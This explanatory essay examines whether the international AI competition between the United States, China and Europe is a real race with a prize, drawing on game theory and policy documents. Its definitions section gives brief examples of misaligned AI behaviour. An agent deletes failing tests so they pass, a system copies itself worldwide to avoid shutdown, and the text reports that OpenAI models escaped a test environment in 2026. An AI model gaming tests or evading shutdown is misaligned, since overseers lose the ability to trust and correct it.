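# The AI race between nations and whether winning it has a prize

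## The competitors, the technology and the words needed

Politicians in Washington, Beijing and elsewhere have talked about artificial intelligence (AI) as an international race for most of a decade, usually assuming that the first country to develop advanced AI will win something large and the others will go without. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration placed the United States in "a race to achieve global dominance". It predicted that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem (roughly, the companies, chips, software and customers together) will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark*, published the same week, describes a competition "with no clear prize or finish line".

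### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A modern AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the program makes predictions about huge quantities of text, code and images, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to improve those predictions. Developers do not program the resulting skills by hand, and they often learn what a new model can do only by testing it.

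A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so a model can lose that status when someone releases a better one. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses "frontier AI" more broadly, to include the robots and agents that developers build on such models. An agent is a system that uses software tools to plan and carry out a multi-step task with little human help.

"Most capable" is also ambiguous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of current systems as "jagged" because a leading model may answer expert-level questions in mathematics but fail to count the objects in a picture. Two models can therefore each be ahead on different tests, and so can two countries.

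Only a few companies work at this level. A September 2026 AFP report on TechCentral.ie lists the leading American developers as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google and Meta. It names DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as the Chinese companies, and ranks their models just behind the top American ones at a fraction of the cost. Analysts told AFP that Moonshot's Kimi K3, from the summer of 2026, was the clearest sign so far that the gap was narrowing. President Trump still claimed a lead of "at least a year" that September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Europe's best-known entrant is Mistral AI, a Paris company that former Google and Meta researchers founded in 2023.

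All of these are companies, and most of them compete hardest with firms from their own country. When a politician says that America is ahead, he means that one or two American firms have a better product than any Chinese firm. That does not mean the American government could use the product as it liked.

The Chinese firms also tend to distribute their models differently. DeepSeek and Moonshot have released open-weight models, which anyone may download, modify and run on their own machines. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier on common benchmarks. It adds that nobody can undo an open-weight release and that users can remove the safeguards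 fairly easily. A country that has never trained a frontier model can therefore run one that is not far behind, which makes it harder to say what the leader has that others lack.

### Compute, and why chips matter

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run AI models. Training consists of an enormous number of simple calculations, and specialised chips, above all those of the American company Nvidia, perform many of them in parallel. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues find that using more computing power in the initial training still produces better models. Developers have also found that a finished model does better on hard problems if it can use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers. A shortage of chips therefore limits both the model a country can build and how much work anyone can get out of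 it.

Chips are also the ingredient that a government can most easily withhold. Ideas spread through published papers and researchers who change jobs, and a model's weights are a file that a thief could copy. Advanced chips are physical objects that very few factories can make and that customs officers can stop at a border. China's leaders knew about this weakness early. In its 2017 AI plan, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council, China's cabinet, listed high-end chips among the things the country lacked.

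Export controls on chips have a gap, because a company can rent computing power in a data centre abroad without importing a chip. The US Commerce Department issued rules against some of this remote access on 16 November 2026, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) reports that experts think the change closes a significant loophole, which had given China the use of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

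China has the advantage in electricity. On its web page for *America's AI Action Plan*, the American government claims world leadership in data centre construction, computing hardware and models, but concedes that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid.

### Five terms for what may come next

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at the level of skilled humans. One example would be a single system that could do the work of a competent tax lawyer, a bridge engineer and a research chemist. Definitions vary. Some people require only good results on written tests, while others require a system that can do a job for months. A country might meet the looser definition years before the stricter one. Since many people treat AGI as the finish line, two governments could disagree about whether the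 race was over.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Such a system might, for example, make medical discoveries in a month that would have taken the world's leading institutes decades. The word has recently gained a much weaker meaning as well, because Trump now prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. He thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House has accordingly named its new talks with China the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". An American official who mentions super intelligence may therefore just mean ordinary AI, such as a chatbot. Researchers still use the older, stronger sense, and the most ambitious claims about a prize depend on it.

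Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. For example, a model finds a more efficient way to train models, and the successor trained this way finds the next improvement sooner. How far this could go is an open question. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow because data or energy runs short, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. A six-month lead would be a much larger gap in capability in the last case than in the other two.

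Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. If a programmer tells an agent to make failing software tests pass, an aligned agent repairs the software, while a misaligned one might delete the tests. Both satisfy the literal instruction, so alignment is harder than giving clear orders.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. An example would be a system that kept running after its operators tried to shut it down because it had already copied itself onto computers around the world. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that there must be no clear path to regaining control. In 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, in what the press calls the Hugging Face incident, and AFP reported worldwide alarm and calls for a pause in development. By the report's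 standard, however, such an escape does not amount to loss of control as long as somebody can find the system and switch it off.

Alignment and control can fail separately, but the serious danger comes when both fail. A badly aligned system is only a nuisance if its operators can stop it, and a system that nobody can control might in principle do no harm if its goals were good. Control also affects whether anyone wins the race, since a country that built a superintelligence it could not control would hold no advantage over its rivals.

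### How the race entered policy

The idea of a national race moved from speeches into laws and treaties-in-waiting over nine years.

- In July 2017 China's State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which in DigiChina's translation speaks of building a "first-mover advantage" (a benefit that comes from being first, whether or not it lasts) and of making China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030.
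- On 1 September 2017 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, told students that the leader in AI would become "the ruler of the world", in the version that Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, reports, and he added, according to AIwire's *Putin* (2017), that a monopoly would be "strongly undesirable".
- On 7 October 2022 the American government announced, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), that it would restrict China's ability both to buy and to manufacture certain high-end chips with military uses.
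- In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems on reasoning problems, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed to DeepSeek that year when he argued for controls on chip exports, as Axios recounts.
- On 23 July 2025 the White House published its action plan under the heading "Winning the Race".
- In late September 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, while Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

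People who quote Putin usually leave out what he said about monopoly. They also overlook the ambiguity of "leader", which AIwire's reporter noticed at the time and had to presume meant a company, a country or a region. Later statements are not much clearer about what winning would mean. China's State Council set a target of a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion renminbi by 2030, but China could reach that figure whatever the United States did. The introduction to the American plan gives no date or measure for "dominance".

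### A race, a prize, and the cost to safety

People who speak of an AI race are usually answering three questions at once: whether the competition is a race, whether the winner gets a prize, and how racing affects safety. The answer to one need not determine the answers to the others.

Calling a competition a race implies that it has an end and that getting there first is what counts. The wartime effort to build an atomic bomb before Germany and the effort to put a man on the moon both had such an end, whereas countries compete over exports and university rankings indefinitely. Axios could find no goal as definite in AI. The closest the industry comes is a machine smarter than people, and no two companies agree on what "smart" means.

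Winning a race may bring little, even if the race is real. The White House describes the space race as a victory to repeat, but Axios notes that the United States and the Soviet Union both retreated from human space exploration for decades after the Americans reached the moon. Whether winning the AI race would bring more depends on how long a lead lasts, whether the leading country can turn it into military or economic power, and whether that country stays in control of what it has built.

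The race's effect on safety depends on what governments and companies believe. If they think second place means ruin, they have a reason to skimp on testing and resist regulation, even if they are wrong about the prize. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, argued in September 2026 that hasty regulation by Congress would mean that "we will lose the race to China". That month, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI "the main battleground" of global competition. Jonathan Czin of the Brookings Institution told AFP that many on the Chinese side suspect that any talk of restraint is a trap to slow China down.

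Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described the result to AFP as a prisoner's dilemma "at two levels". Neither a company nor a country can risk slowing down alone while it fears that its rivals will keep going, even if all of them would be safer at a slower pace. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* says only that competitive pressures "may partly determine" the risk of loss of control. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues accept that companies and nations often compete over capabilities, but say that rivals often share an interest in research on managing the risks, at least where it does not touch sensitive intellectual property.

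## What makes a competition a race, and when it is zero-sum

### Four conditions for a race

A competition is a race in the full sense when the competitors want the same thing, everyone can recognise when one of them gets it, arriving first brings a reward that later arrivals miss, and arriving second brings a loss. Many serious rivalries don't meet all four conditions. Competition over economic output is one example, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that there is no GDP race.

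The Moon landing comes close to meeting all four conditions. American and Soviet engineers both wanted to put people on the Moon, television showed the finish live, and most of the glory went to the Americans. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, accept that the race metaphor may have suited this case. But the Soviet Union lost little by being beaten, since it could defend itself as well after the landing as before it.

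The race to develop a pandemic vaccine has a shared goal and a clear finish, which is a regulator's approval. The first producer gets the early orders, and its country may get the early doses. But the race has no obvious loser. In December 2020, American regulators authorised Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine a week after Pfizer and BioNTech's, and Moderna still sold billions of dollars' worth. The faster vaccine also made people waiting for the slower one better off.

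Electrification had no finish line at which one country won. A latecomer could buy generators and motors that others had spent decades improving. Much of the gain came from rebuilding factories around electric motors, which a country could do without having been the first to install electric street lighting.

Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits on chips, looks more like a race with a prize. The goal was a machine that chipmakers could use in mass production. The Dutch company ASML built one, and its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon gave up. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in this field have lasted for decades.

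People disagree about whether AI meets each of the four conditions. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, denies that the two countries share a goal. In his view, the United States is sprinting towards AGI while China concentrates on using good-enough AI in industry and abroad. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also thinks that the strong version of the race story is almost exclusively Western, and that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. If so, the companies share a goal that the nations may not.

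Even a race to AGI may have no clear finish. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) notes that some experts question whether anyone could tell when AGI had arrived. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist quoted in *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), says that there is no finish line and that the competitors will be "constantly racing". He wonders whether the leading companies are building something like an ever faster car, where a top speed of 500 miles an hour matters to racing drivers but everyone else could manage with 100. In AI, the people who would benefit from the extra capability are those working on cybersecurity and some cutting-edge research.

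The reward for winning and the loss from coming second depend largely on whether AI can give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals if it chooses. According to *Against racing to AGI*, any AI that powerful would be a plausible target for a race, whether or not it counted as AGI. Without such an advantage, coming second is much less frightening, because the other nations could at least resist the winner together and might catch up in time.

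The companies and governments involved are plainly in a hurry, but that proves little about whether going fast benefits them. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines telling a room full of chess champions, all playing aggressively, that they are not at a chess tournament. They would find this absurd, and she admits that people who say they are racing have a fair objection when she doubts it. But her claim is about incentives. Going fast in AI may not be good even for the people doing it, and they may be racing without any reward for arriving first.

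### Races that never finish

Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, argue that competition in military AI has no endpoint because countries go on accumulating dangerous capabilities. A country could win for good only by permanently disabling its rival, whether by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson think this is far from what people normally mean by winning a race, and that politicians who do mean it should say so openly. They still consider an American lead worth having, as it would be in any other globally competitive industry.

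Prasad and Welch had in effect already answered this argument in *AI Race*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk from the period of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. They agree that the AI race has no clear endpoint but think the United States has to run it anyway, because in some races, whoever is behind at any moment suffers for it.

Prasad and Welch call a race definite if it has a clear finish line, if the runners' positions before the finish hardly matter, and if the result is permanent. The tortoise and the hare ran a definite race, since the hare's early lead was worth nothing. An indefinite race has no clear finish, the runners' positions matter throughout, and any win or loss can be reversed. They illustrate this kind of race with the joke about two hikers and a bear, in which one hiker stops to put on running shoes because he only has to outrun his friend.

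The article's historical example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Germany passed five laws between 1898 and 1912 to enlarge its fleet. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which was faster and much better armed than other battleships, and both countries hurried to build more like it. Neither could gain an irreversible lead, because the other could always build another ship. Yet Germany feared that Britain would attack if the German fleet fell behind even temporarily. An editor's note adds that both navies had neglected submarines, so competitors in an indefinite race may also be measuring the wrong thing.

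In the AI race, the worry is that if China caught up with the United States but did not expect to stay level, its leaders might decide to attack Taiwan while they could. Prasad and Welch call this now-or-never pressure "temporal claustrophobia", a phrase they take from the historian Nick Mulder, and conclude that the United States should widen its lead.

The conclusion is less well supported than the premise. In one of Mulder's examples, Japan attacked the United States in late 1941 because its leaders thought their position was getting worse and expected to become more dependent on the United States. If China expected an American lead to grow, it could therefore face the same pressure to strike. Arbel and Tokson warn that a state may strike first if it thinks its rival is close to a superweapon.

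Prasad and Welch also say that the country with economically transformative AI might pull away exponentially. If that happened, the loser could not recover, and the race would have been definite after all. They rightly point out that even a race without a finish can be harmful, because being behind can be dangerous for as long as it lasts.

Other writers classify the competition by what counts as success. Graylin distinguishes four types:

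- A simple race is a contest to be first to a benchmark, a standard test of ability. It has a finish and a single winner, but in AI the lead changes hands monthly.
- In an arms race, each side relies on secrecy and on denying technology to the other.
- An innovation race has many rounds and many winners, as in robotics or clean energy.
- A platform race never ends, and success depends on how many people build on a country's models and services.

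In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five simultaneous AI races between the United States and China. The two countries are competing to develop AGI, to get AI into their armed forces and intelligence agencies, to spread it through their economies, and to supply the chips, data centres and technical standards that the rest of the world uses. The fifth is a "race to the bottom", in which both sides cut corners on safety. Kahl and Mitre want both countries to stay out of it.

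Jackson calls these five races a pentathlon. The comparison is slightly misleading, since AI has no agreed way of combining the events into one score, as a pentathlon does. A Foreign Affairs essay that appears on QOSHE as *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) argues that an edge in one area does not automatically carry over to the others, so different countries might end up leading in different areas.

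Jackson himself thinks that even if the race has a finish line, crossing it will only start a stream of benefits, along with a stream of costs from accidents and misuse. He borrows the idea of a sprint to advanced AI, followed by a marathon of putting it to use, from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. A country that lost the sprint could still come out ahead if its AI caused less damage along the way. Jackson supports this with hypothetical scenarios, which illustrate how the country that arrives first might not gain the most but don't forecast that outcome.

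### When one side's gain is the other's loss

Whether a competition is a race is a separate question from whether it is zero-sum. The Open University's *Forms of interdependence* defines an interaction as zero-sum if one side's gains exactly match the other's losses, so that the total is zero. The total is above zero in a positive-sum interaction and below zero in a negative-sum one. Arms races can be negative-sum, because each state may spend vast amounts without becoming any safer.

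Suppose two countries, A and B, care only about which of them has the better AI model. Being ahead is worth 1, being behind is worth −1, and a tie is worth 0. Each country can invest heavily or hold back, and they tie if they make the same choice. Each cell lists A's result first.

| Contest for rank | B invests | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests** | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| **A holds back** | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

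The payoffs in every cell add up to zero. No outcome is better for both countries than any other, so they have nothing to negotiate about. But real investment costs money. If it costs each country half a point, both end up at −0.5 if they both invest and at 0 if they both hold back. The contest is then no longer zero-sum, and an agreement could help both sides. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Aalok Mehta described to AFP.

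Now suppose the same countries use AI to look for medical treatments. A country that invests finds one treatment, worth 4 to its own people and 1 to people in the other country, who get it later and pay more for it. Investing costs 1.

| Contest for cures | B invests | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests** | 4, 4 | 3, 1 |
| **A holds back** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

The totals here are 8, 4, 4 and 0. Each country does better by investing, but its success never harms the other, and even a country that does nothing gets 1. National income is similar. A Chinese factory that becomes more productive does not take output away from an American one, although an individual American company may lose customers to it.

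Whether AI looks zero-sum depends partly on how people measure success. Kahl and Mitre quote David Sacks, speaking as the White House's AI czar, as saying that America is winning if 80 per cent of the world uses American AI technology and losing if 80 per cent uses Chinese. Market shares always add up to 100 per cent, so one country can raise its share only at the expense of others, even if the market grows tenfold and every customer benefits.

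### Goods that two countries can use at once

A good is rivalrous if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. A sandwich is both rivalrous and excludable. Fish in the open sea are rivalrous but not easily excludable, so fishing fleets hurry to catch them. A subscription television channel is excludable but not rivalrous, because an extra viewer takes nothing from the others.

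*Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) uses this distinction to argue that "AI race" is a misnomer. Babic and Wong say that two parties typically race for something rivalrous and non-excludable, like the fish, and that AI models have the opposite properties. The models are excludable, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, shut Chinese users out of the company's GPT models. They are also not strictly rivalrous, since one person's use of DeepSeek's open-weight models does not interfere with another's, though Babic and Wong accept that each extra user uses some energy. They think that AI resembles a stag hunt, a game in which the players get the best result by cooperating.

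A country does not use up a model by running it, but models are only part of what countries compete for. Advanced chips are rivalrous, since a chip in a Texan data centre cannot also be in Shanghai. A good researcher's time is rivalrous too. People also race for things that become excludable only when somebody wins. Two drug companies may race to make the same discovery because the first to patent it can exclude the other, even though the knowledge is not rivalrous. A country might race for AI for the same reason, if it expected that it could keep the results to itself.

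### Relative gains

On 9 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China if the American government received 25 per cent of the price. The buyer and the seller would both profit, but critics such as Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of selling out national security. Babic and Wong reply that the critics overlook cheaper electronics for American households and the influence America gains when others depend on its technology. But cheaper electronics would not reassure someone who worries about what China will do with the chips.

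International relations scholars call this a concern with relative gains. A state that pursues absolute gains wants to be better off than before, while one that pursues relative gains wants to gain more than the other side. The Open University's *Relative gains* gives two reasons for pursuing relative gains, both from the realist school, which holds that states must protect themselves because nobody else will. A rival can turn economic growth into military strength, and it can threaten a state that depends on it. Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, argued in 1979 that even large gains for both sides will not produce cooperation while each "fears how the other will use its increased capabilities".

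To see how this affects shared gains, suppose a government values any outcome at its own gain minus *r* times its rival's gain, where *r* measures how much the rivalry matters to it. If *r* is 0, the table for cures stays the same. If *r* is 1, the result when both countries invest falls from 4 each to 0 each, and a country that invests alone gets 2 while the other gets −2. These are the payoffs from the contest for rank, doubled. The treatments work as well as before, but each government would now prefer that the other country's patients go without them. If *r* is one half, both countries get 2 when they both invest. In general, the total shrinks to (1 − *r*) times its original size, so security rivalry can make a shared gain partly zero-sum without eliminating it.

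How large *r* should be for the United States and China is a political judgement. Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, thinks the answer depends partly on whether the two countries are struggling for survival, like the powers in the Second World War, or competing for advantage, as in the Cold War. Being second to build the atomic bomb would have mattered greatly in the Second World War, but it is less clear that it did in the Cold War.

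Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states. He argued that they matter much less if the underlying situation is not already a prisoner's dilemma, and less again if there are more than two competitors. To see why more competitors make a difference, suppose that a deal would give country A a gain of 4 and country B a gain of 6, and that A cares only about relative gains. If A and B are the only countries, A falls behind by 2 and refuses. If a third country, C, gains nothing from the deal, A's rivals gain only 3 on average, which is less than A gains, so A has a reason to sign.

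In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), the realist Joseph Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist case instead of confronting it, and Snidal answered with an additional proof that did not rely on those assumptions. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System*, changed two other assumptions, so that states compared their gains in percentages and new states formed when old ones broke up. He found that relative gains could then continue to inhibit cooperation under many conditions. The assumption about percentages could well apply to AI, but the one about break-ups does not, since new AI powers do not form when existing ones break up.

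The number of competitors depends on which part of AI is in question. Furman told Sweet that there are two major players and that Europe is not in the running at the frontier. This is close to the case where Snidal agrees with the realists, so their argument is stronger for frontier models than for most trade. More countries compete in using AI. Babic and Wong mention Saudi Arabia's plan to become the third-largest AI market and India's growing supply of engineers. If the United States refused a profitable deal with China on medical AI, for example, it would lose ground to those countries as well.

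## What the United States, China and Europe are each trying to win

Countries are in a race only if they want the same thing. Their plans and budgets are the best evidence of what governments want, although published plans are partly advertising, and officials often sound more alarmed when they speak to voters.

### The United States wants several kinds of lead

In his message at the front of the July 2025 Action Plan, Trump demands "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the plan itself, the White House divides this into more ordinary aims. It wants American companies to have the most powerful AI systems and lead the world in applying them. It wants allies to build on American chips, models and applications, and it wants the armed forces to adopt AI fast enough to stay ahead of every other military.

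Only some of these aims, such as having the most powerful systems, require China to lose. The White House also thinks the main obstacle to benefiting from AI is slow adoption by large, established organisations, particularly in health care, and faster adoption would take nothing away from China.

The plan's chapter on innovation calls for the United States to remain the leading pioneer of future breakthroughs and directs intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects. It doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, or describe any system whose completion would end the race.

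The idea that losing would be final comes from speeches. On 8 September 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told a Breitbart News event that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", and indicated that America's large defence budget would not protect the country. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* suggests that he was aiming at Americans who object to data centres near their homes. According to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*, he also argued that America could not pause because China wouldn't, and complained that technology companies had explained AI badly to the public.

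Bessent may well have meant his September claim, since in June he had already called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). But in April he had put the American lead at only three to six months, according to the Miami Herald, and China's armed forces plainly still matter to the United States despite that lead. His September claim can therefore only be true of a much larger lead, and in the reports he does not explain how China would get one.

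He was milder in November, when he told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries' interests would not always coincide and described plans to exchange methods of testing models. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the arrangement includes no commitment to slow down.

Trump spoke on 19 November at a meeting that Xi chaired during the Shenzhen summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies. He called the United States the world leader in "superintelligence", his term for AI in general, and rejected "any form of globalist regulation". The Daily Jagran (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI has "some bad elements" and that it is producing prosperity around the globe. Trump was describing a position that America already holds and wants to keep, which fits a competition without a finish line better than it fits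 Bessent's all-or-nothing version.

Private companies, rather than the federal government, pay for most of America's frontier effort. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft buy the chips and build the data centres, while the government's infrastructure plan relies heavily on faster permits, federal land and a better electricity grid. In practice, America's goal at the frontier is largely whatever a few companies are trying to build, and some of them say they are building AGI.

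### China sets targets for use, and talks of a battleground

China's main statement of its goals for AI is the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually known as the "AI Plus" plan. The State Council wants smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035, China should have fully entered what the State Council calls the intelligent economy and smart society.

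The plan does not specify what its percentages are a share of. Its examples of smart devices include AI-powered phones, connected cars, home appliances and wearables, so buying a new phone might count. Still, the plan clearly emphasizes using AI. The State Council wants it in crop breeding, factory design, teaching, elder care and disaster warnings. A companion policy for manufacturing, in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for 1,000 benchmark enterprises. China could meet all these targets even if the United States did better.

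The same plan has a more competitive side. It calls for breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters, research on new model architectures, and greater ability to use AI for national security. It promises more public money and more "patient capital" (investment that can wait years for a return). It gives no total, so readers can't use its spending plans to judge how much the frontier matters compared with adoption.

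Xi's speeches in 2026 present AI as a shared project. In Shanghai in July, he said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create new injustices. The Daily Jagran reports that he later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies. On 18 November, he urged business leaders at APEC to deepen cooperation on AI, according to Gulf News' *Chinese President calls for stronger AI cooperation at APEC CEO Summit 2026* (2026). The next day, he asked for a "nondiscriminatory environment" for cooperation on innovation, according to *Remarks by Xi Jinping at the 33rd APEC Economic Leaders' Meeting* (2026).

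These speeches are compatible with wanting to win. China cannot buy the best chips, so it has an interest in ending discrimination. Chinese companies also gain influence when foreigners build on their free models. The State Council calls AI an international public good, but it also wants Chinese open-source projects to be internationally influential. The White House likewise wants the United States to have leading open models because they could become global standards and therefore have "geostrategic value".

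Other Chinese figures are openly competitive. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security who called AI "the main battleground", also described it as a new track for rivalry between major powers, according to AFP's report on TechCentral.ie. Chen runs an intelligence service, so it is his job to look for threats, but he also holds ministerial office. Victor Gao, the vice-president of a Chinese think tank, is not a minister. He said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", in a speech that NDTV Profit also covers. His concern is close to Bessent's, with the countries reversed. Each man could think that his country must keep up with the other without wanting it to dominate.

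Some Chinese companies share their American competitors' goals. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual cloud conference that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate aim was artificial superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. The chief executives of Moonshot and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, say their mission is to reach AGI by scaling up language models, according to American Affairs.

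### Kahl's case that the two are on different paths

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy under President Biden, argues against the idea of a single race in his Foreign Affairs essay *The Myth of the AI Race*. He notes that American companies control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies around 10 per cent, which lets the Americans train larger models and serve more customers. But the difference between the best American and Chinese models is already marginal for drafting text, translating documents, writing routine code and running customer service chatbots.

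Kahl therefore expects China to do well with cheaper models that are good enough, and with AI in machines and factories, while America keeps its lead in the most advanced services. He calls the likely result an "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which two AI powers lead in different areas. He thinks selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China makes this more likely, because the chips could help Chinese companies spread their technology abroad.

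Many observers also think China has different priorities. Dean Ball, who helped draft the American Action Plan, writes in Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* that China does not seem especially convinced that AGI is coming. He thinks it is betting on robots, drones and self-driving cars, and on quickly following American models with open ones. Jan Krikke argues in Asia Times that the real danger for America is winning with speculative breakthroughs and then failing to use AI across its economy.

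China's strategy may reflect its limited computing power rather than a lack of interest in AGI. With a seventh of America's compute, even leaders who badly wanted AGI might concentrate on factories and let American companies pay for the expensive experiments. A government with no interest in AGI might do the same, so the "AI Plus" plan doesn't show what China would do if it had more chips.

The evidence about companies supports this reply. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* accepts that the big Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, though its main point is that most Chinese companies care more about things like robotics. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* leaves open where Beijing falls between racing hard for the frontier and concentrating on adoption while occasionally releasing a large model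 to keep the Americans focused on the frontier.

Kahl's forecast also assumes that the different parts of the competition stay fairly separate. If a frontier model could design better robots and chips by itself, a lead in models would soon become a lead in the rest. Kahl is right that this does not happen automatically today, since having an excellent chatbot does not give a country a battery industry.

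Kahl's argument is therefore stronger on what each country is good at than on what each ultimately wants. How Chinese companies use any additional advanced chips may provide more evidence. Using them mostly to serve customers with existing models would support Kahl, while using them mostly to attempt much larger training runs would support his critics. Having different aims need not make either country slow down. According to Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, the Chinese authorities' position is that Americans who fear their own AI are welcome to slow it down, but China won't slow its progress for them.

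### Europe as contestant, customer and supplier

The European Union says it is in the race. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that global leadership was "still up for grabs". She announced InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment, including €20 billion for "gigafactories". Companies had pledged about €150 billion of the total, so most of the money would be private.

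The Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* followed in April 2025. It calls for at least 13 "AI factories", which give researchers and companies access to supercomputers, and up to five gigafactories, each with around 100,000 advanced chips for training very large models. The plan also covers data, skills, adoption by businesses and simpler rules. It shares the Chinese plan's emphasis on industrial use and the American plan's goal of producing frontier models.

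Mistral is Europe's best candidate at the frontier. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, and in February 2026 it said it would invest €1.2 billion in data centres in Sweden. These are large sums for a European start-up, but Kahl says American companies plan to spend trillions of dollars. No European developer appears in AFP's September 2026 report on the competition. Bessent told reporters that month that America and China were first and second "by a lot".

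Mistral can still build a good business by selling to European banks, armies and governments that don't want to depend on a foreign supplier. That is a much more modest aim than beating OpenAI, and probably easier to achieve.

For now, Europe is mainly a customer. Its gigafactories are meant to make it more independent, but they will probably need a large order of chips from Nvidia, an American company. AI adoption was also low when the Commission wrote its plan. In 2024, 13.5 per cent of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office.

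Europe has more power as a supplier. ASML is still the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Nvidia's chips and the models that depend on them could not have improved as they have without ASML.

But Europe can't easily use this power independently. The machines contain important American components, and Washington pressed the Dutch to block the sales. The Dutch government also controls the export licences, so the Commission can't simply trade them for something it wants. If Europe withheld machines from chipmakers in Taiwan or the United States, it would also cut off the factories that make its own advanced chips.

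ASML put €1.3 billion into Mistral's 2025 funding round and became its largest shareholder. The deal linked Europe's strongest position in AI, chipmaking equipment, with its most ambitious AI developer, but it did not give Mistral any chips that its competitors couldn't buy. Europe wants to compete in frontier AI but buys it from others. Its strongest source of influence is the chipmaking machines that both the United States and China want.

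### How the competitiveness argument delayed the AI Act

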